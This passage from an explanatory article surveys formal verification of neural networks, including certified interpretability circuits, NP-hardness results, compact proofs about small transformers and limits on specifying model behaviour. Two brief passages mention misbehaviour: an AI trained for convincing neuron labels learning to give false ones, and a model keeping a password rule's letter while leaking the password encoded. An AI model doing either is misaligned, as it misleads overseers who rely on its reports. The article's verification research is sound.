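| Every sequence of 20 numbers | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ years |

Some of this work is avoidable, because if many source inputs produce the same activations at the swapped location, only one of them needs to be checked. But a faster computer would not help much with language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each extra token in the prompt multiplies the number of inputs by 50,000. A proof about prompts of realistic length therefore has to cover huge numbers of inputs at once.

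### Bounding a region of inputs

*Neural network verification* aims to prove claims about every input in a region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of forbidden outputs. It tries either to find an allowed input that leads to a forbidden output or to prove that none exists.

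A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. Let the input $x$ be any number from −1 to 1, and let

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The output $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, so it never exceeds 1. The crudest way to look for a proof is to pass ranges through the network instead of numbers. Both hidden neurons lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1, because the calculation allows both neurons to be 1 at the same time, although one of them is always 0.

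A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line in $x$. Between −1 and 1, $h_1$ is never above $(x+1)/2$ and $h_2$ is never above $(1-x)/2$. When we add the two lines, $x$ cancels:

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1.$$

Another option is to split the problem into cases. If $x$ is at least 0, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x$. If $x$ is at most 0, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = -x$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1. With enough splits, this gives an exact answer for any network of such neurons, but every neuron that needs a split can double the number of cases. Modern verifiers combine the two methods and split only where the lines are too loose.

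Suppose someone proposes that $h_1$ alone explains the network near $x = 0.1$. The network and this one-neuron circuit both give 0.1 at that point, so a test there finds no difference. But between −0.1 and 0.3 they can differ by as much as 0.1, because $h_2$ becomes active when $x$ is negative.

A verifier comparing a circuit with a network should consider both at once. For inputs $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, the network and the circuit each give an output in that same range. If we require both to receive the same $x$, we find that their outputs are exactly equal, whereas bounding each output separately shows only that they differ by at most 0.2.

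### A network and its circuit in one query

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in February 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan put a network and a copy of its circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and have a verifier check that

$$\text{for every } z \text{ in the region:} \quad |N(z) - C(z)| \le \delta,$$

where $N$ is the network's score for the correct class, $C$ is the circuit's score for it, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. The region consists of small boxes around three images, within which every pixel may change by a fixed amount. Their procedure starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, setting its output to zero. The component goes only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance.

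For comparison, they ran the same procedure with an ordinary test that checked the tolerance only on the three images. They then used the verifier to count how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the boxes.

| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit size, tested and certified | Tested circuits that hold in the whole region | Average time, tested and certified |
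|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 and 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

Every certified circuit holds throughout the region, because the procedure accepts only circuits that do. The certified circuits are only slightly larger than the tested ones, so certification mainly adds computing time.

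The ordinary test was a weak comparison because it never used altered images, so the table doesn't show how a circuit would do if it had been tested on thousands of slightly altered ones. The percentages also depend on the size of the boxes and the choice of tolerance. For handwritten digits, 46 percent of tested circuits held when each pixel could change by 0.005, 19.2 percent when it could change by 0.01, and none when it could change by 0.05. The certified circuits for the largest boxes barely simplified the network, keeping an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. Under a different rule, which only required a circuit to preserve half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, 73 percent of the tested circuits held.

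A second guarantee is closer to an interchange intervention. The base image stays fixed, and the components outside the circuit take the values they would have on a source image. The verifier proves that the output stays within the tolerance for every source image in a region. The guarantee covers infinitely many swaps, but the prediction is always that the swap makes little difference. Of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to an average, between 33 and 63 percent passed this check. Finding a certified circuit for the small photographs took an hour and a half on average.

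Each guarantee covers far more images than anyone could sample, but only a tiny fraction of all possible images. If a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, a change of up to 0.01 allows at least three values for each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, so one box contains at least $10^{374}$ images. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible images of that size, and the proof doesn't cover a newly drawn digit unless it falls in one of the boxes.

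The tolerance is another limit. For digits, it allows the score for the correct class to differ by up to 2 and places no condition on the scores for the other classes, so the network and a certified circuit could still choose different digits. The networks are also very small. The one for digits has 10,479 parameters and classifies 95.2 percent of test images correctly. Even at this size, the verifier timed out on between 1 and 5 percent of the checks on the tested circuits, and Hadad and colleagues left those cases out of the percentages.

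A proof that a circuit agrees with the network also doesn't show that it is the only circuit that does. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two true-or-false inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The network combines the components with "exclusive or", written $\oplus$, which is true when exactly one of two values is true. The first component computes $x_2$, the second computes $x_1$ and the fourth computes $x_1 \oplus x_2$. The others are duplicates or always false, and the network outputs $x_2$. Two circuits with no component in common match this output on every input. One is the first component alone, and the other is the second and fourth together, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$.

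### Why no method is fast for every network

Verifying networks of this kind is *NP-hard*, as Katz and colleagues showed in 2017. This means that a verifier that was fast on every network would also give fast solutions to thousands of problems for which nobody knows any, including the hardest logic puzzles. The reason is that networks can do logic. For inputs that are 0 or 1,

$$a \oplus b = \max(0, a - b) + \max(0, b - a),$$

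which takes two neurons, and other logical operations are just as easy to build. One can therefore turn any logic puzzle into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its input solves the puzzle. Proving that the network never outputs 1 then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

Finding a short explanation can be harder still. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied how to explain a single decision by naming the inputs that matter. If a network computes "and" and its inputs are true and false, the false input is enough to settle the answer. The general goal is to find a small set of inputs that settles the answer with a given probability when the others are random. Deciding whether such a set of a given size exists is among the hardest problems in the class $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$, which contains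 all of NP and probably much more.

Wäldchen and colleagues also showed that even a nearly smallest set is hard to find. With $d$ inputs, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha$ above zero, unless P = NP. The set of all $d$ inputs is at most $d$ times as large as the smallest, so in the worst case a fast algorithm can hardly improve on choosing every input.

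Searching for circuits is similarly difficult. Even the digit network's 31 neurons allow $2^{31}$, or about two billion, possible circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *Evaluating Explanations* that search algorithms typically find only approximately optimal circuits.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The verifier settled at least 95 percent of the checks on the four small image networks. But unless P = NP, the results rule out a general method that is fast on every network. Anyone who wants a proof about a large network therefore has to use something special about that network, and an explanation of how it works is an obvious candidate.

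### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross and colleagues call a proof *compact* if a computer can check it with little work. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computing, while running it on none proves only that the accuracy is at least 0 percent. If the network is run on half of the inputs and is right on all of them, its accuracy must be at least 50 percent. Understanding how the network works should make it possible to prove a higher minimum accuracy with the same amount of computing.

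Each of their transformers finds the largest of four numbers with a single attention head. The head takes a weighted average of information from all the numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. It then copies this information to the output, so the largest number usually dominates.

This lets a computer skip most sequences. In the sequence 5, 12, 9, 7, the largest number is 12 and the last is 7. Simpler versions keep the 12 and the final 7 but contain at most one other number from the original, such as 5, 12, 5, 7 and 9, 12, 9, 7. Because the head computes a weighted average, a mixture of other numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them does alone. If the network answers 12 for all the simpler sequences, it must also answer 12 for the original. The computer therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. For sequences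 of 20 numbers, this would reduce the work from more than $10^{36}$ steps to roughly $10^{8}$.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
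| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The trick in the last row can tighten a bound by using a little knowledge of the functions, with almost no extra computation. Suppose we need the minimum of $f(y) + g(y, z)$, where $f$ is 0 when $y = 0$ and 10 when $y = 1$, and $g$ is 10 or 11 when $y = 0$ and 0 or 1 when $y = 1$, depending on $z$. Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, which is too low because it uses $y = 0$ in one part and $y = 1$ in the other. But $g$ hardly depends on $z$, so we can move its average over $z$ into the first part. The first part is then 10.5 for either value of $y$, what remains of $g$ is at least −0.5, and the bound is 10, the true minimum.

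These proofs establish a lower bound on average accuracy, so they belong with the proved averages in the earlier table of sampled and proved claims. They also contain a stronger claim about individual sequences. The second strategy goes through the sequences in groups and counts a sequence as correct only if the argument guarantees the right answer for it. With a proved accuracy of 95.3 percent, the network is therefore certain to be right on a specific set of about 16 million sequences. It also gets all but about 13,000 of the remaining 790,000 or so right, but the proof can't establish this.

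Gross told Filan that one could use the same strategies for a different input distribution, or for a claim that no bad input exists, because they bound the worst case in each group before combining the groups. The resulting bounds might be much worse.

### Wrong explanations and weak bounds

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two shuffles of five objects into the single shuffle with the same effect. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Earlier researchers had proposed two incompatible explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third.

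Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. In this network, all pairs of shuffles are equivalent after relabelling, so a single run shows how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. The program then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 10 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must also give the right answer.

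The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every input. It established an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks, but established nothing for about half of them. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not fit the explanation. In some, for example, a quantity varied across a group of neurons when it should have been the same. The proof from one of the earlier explanations gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0 percent for every network.

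The program's bound holds even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation makes the idealised network differ too much from the real one, which weakens the bound but can't raise it above the true accuracy. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) has no such protection, and a contrived alignment can raise it to 100 percent. A contrived explanation that works as a lookup table could also give a tight bound, but the proof would then be about as long as one that runs the network on every input, and that length would show that the explanation was contrived.

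Wu and colleagues also repeated the causal interventions that earlier researchers had used to support their explanation, this time on a network for which that explanation could not be true. The results pointed in the same direction as before. They conclude that interventions can count strongly against an explanation but support one only weakly. They argue the reverse for proofs, where a tight bound strongly supports an explanation but a useless bound may only mean that the proof was too pessimistic. The explanation that gave 0 percent did describe real regularities in the networks.

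### Small errors that add up

Every explanation of a network leaves something out, and a proof based on it has to assume that the omitted part causes the largest possible error. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer network. The pattern that makes larger numbers receive more attention is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the same matrix, so ignoring the rest causes only a small error. But this matrix is a product of several others. When they simplified each of those separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

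In a deep network, errors can also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for this. If $e_l$ is the largest possible gap between the real activations and the explained ones after layer $l$, then

$$e_l \le K e_{l-1} + r_l,$$

where $K$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and $r_l$ is the new error that the explanation makes in that layer. With $K = 2$ and a new error of 0.01 in each layer, the bound is 0.15 after four layers and 41 after twelve. The real gap may stay tiny throughout, because errors in different layers usually don't line up.

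The formula comes from the attempt on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. The researchers trained a *crosscoder*, an auxiliary network like a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations in many layers with one set of features. They then worked out how to turn a crosscoder into a proof about the model's average loss on a dataset. Earlier compact proofs required people to devise a new argument for every model and task, and their method would automate most of that work.

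Much of the error arises where several features affect the same neuron, because the proof treats features separately. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30 percent of the total feature input to a neuron. When the researchers penalised such overlaps during training, this share rose to 60 percent with almost no loss of accuracy in reproducing the activations. A stronger penalty raised it to 92 percent but increased the reconstruction error by a quarter. This gave meaningful bounds for some individual layers, but not for the whole model.

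Another approach is to change the network. Gross described projects that fine-tune a network to suppress activity that serves no purpose, so that a proof no longer has to allow for it. This is harder when the activity is noise in one part of the network but useful in another. In that case, he suggested, one would have to arrange the network's features systematically. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always almost perpendicular, so they hardly interfere, but proving this for 10,000 of them means checking about 50 million pairs. If the directions follow a known pattern, a short argument can cover all the pairs. The resulting proof would apply only to the modified network.

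### Proofs written by AI

Language models can now help verify software. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), a language model suggests proof steps and a search program explores where they lead. Two models proved almost none of the test theorems this way before fine-tuning, and each proved about 60 percent afterward. A proof checker examines the proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

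This could greatly reduce the work needed for projects such as seL4, whose proof took about 20 person-years. It could also help with neural networks, since people have written most compact proofs by hand. But even a perfect mathematician can't find a short proof where none exists. If a network contains thousands of small effects that cancel for no simple reason, the mathematician would have to check them at length or accept a weak bound.

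Gross sees another use for proofs in automated research. When an AI system labels a network's neurons in words, people can't easily tell whether the labels are right, and a system trained to produce convincing labels may learn to produce false ones. If the system has to produce a proof instead, a computer can grade the proof by its length and the tightness of its bound.

### What would the specification be?

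Even a perfect proof method needs a statement to prove. For the transformers that compare four numbers, the specification is that the output is the largest of the four. A kernel's specification describes what each operation may do. Nobody has written a comparable specification of what a language model should output for every possible prompt.

A claim about an explanation can in principle be specified precisely, because the high-level model is the specification and exact abstraction on a stated set of inputs is a precise claim whether or not the network behaves well. Claims about conduct are harder to specify. Average loss on a dataset is easy to define, but a model with a low loss can still give someone instructions for a weapon. A rule that the model must never output a certain password is just as precise, but a model could comply and still reveal the password backwards or in code. "Never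 reveal the password" is closer to what people want, but it has no accepted mathematical definition.

Optimists reply that a specification can be useful without being complete. The theorem of Gross and colleagues applies to any measure of performance that someone can define formally, so better definitions could be added as people find them. Optimists also cite a proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. It would combine a safety specification with a mathematical model of the world, so that a proof could cover the effects of an AI system's actions as well as its words. The proof would then assume that the world model is accurate, which is much more doubtful than the accuracy of seL4's model of a processor.

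For some tasks, we can also avoid the problem by verifying what the language model produces. If a model writes a sorting program together with a proof that the program sorts correctly, a checker can confirm this without any knowledge of the model. The specification is then the ordinary one for sorting. This works for programs and mathematics, but not for advice, conversation or most of what people use language models for. Even specifications for software can leave out something users expect, such as the missing rule about duplicate requests in IronFleet.

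People close to the work disagree about whether proofs can ever scale to large networks. Gross told Filan in 2025 that he had not yet seen anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the extension to much larger models an open problem. The results so far are a reason for caution, because the guarantees became useless as soon as researchers moved from toy tasks to a whole language model, even though that model was tiny by current standards.

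ARC hopes to keep the mathematical explanation without requiring a proof. Gross and colleagues mention a similar option, replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. Such an estimate could treat small unexplained effects as independent, so that they mostly cancel. In the earlier example of 10,000 unused mechanisms, the effects typically total 1, but a worst-case proof would have to allow for 100. The estimate is probably much closer to the truth for ordinary inputs, but an adversary would look for an input on which the effects add up instead of cancelling.
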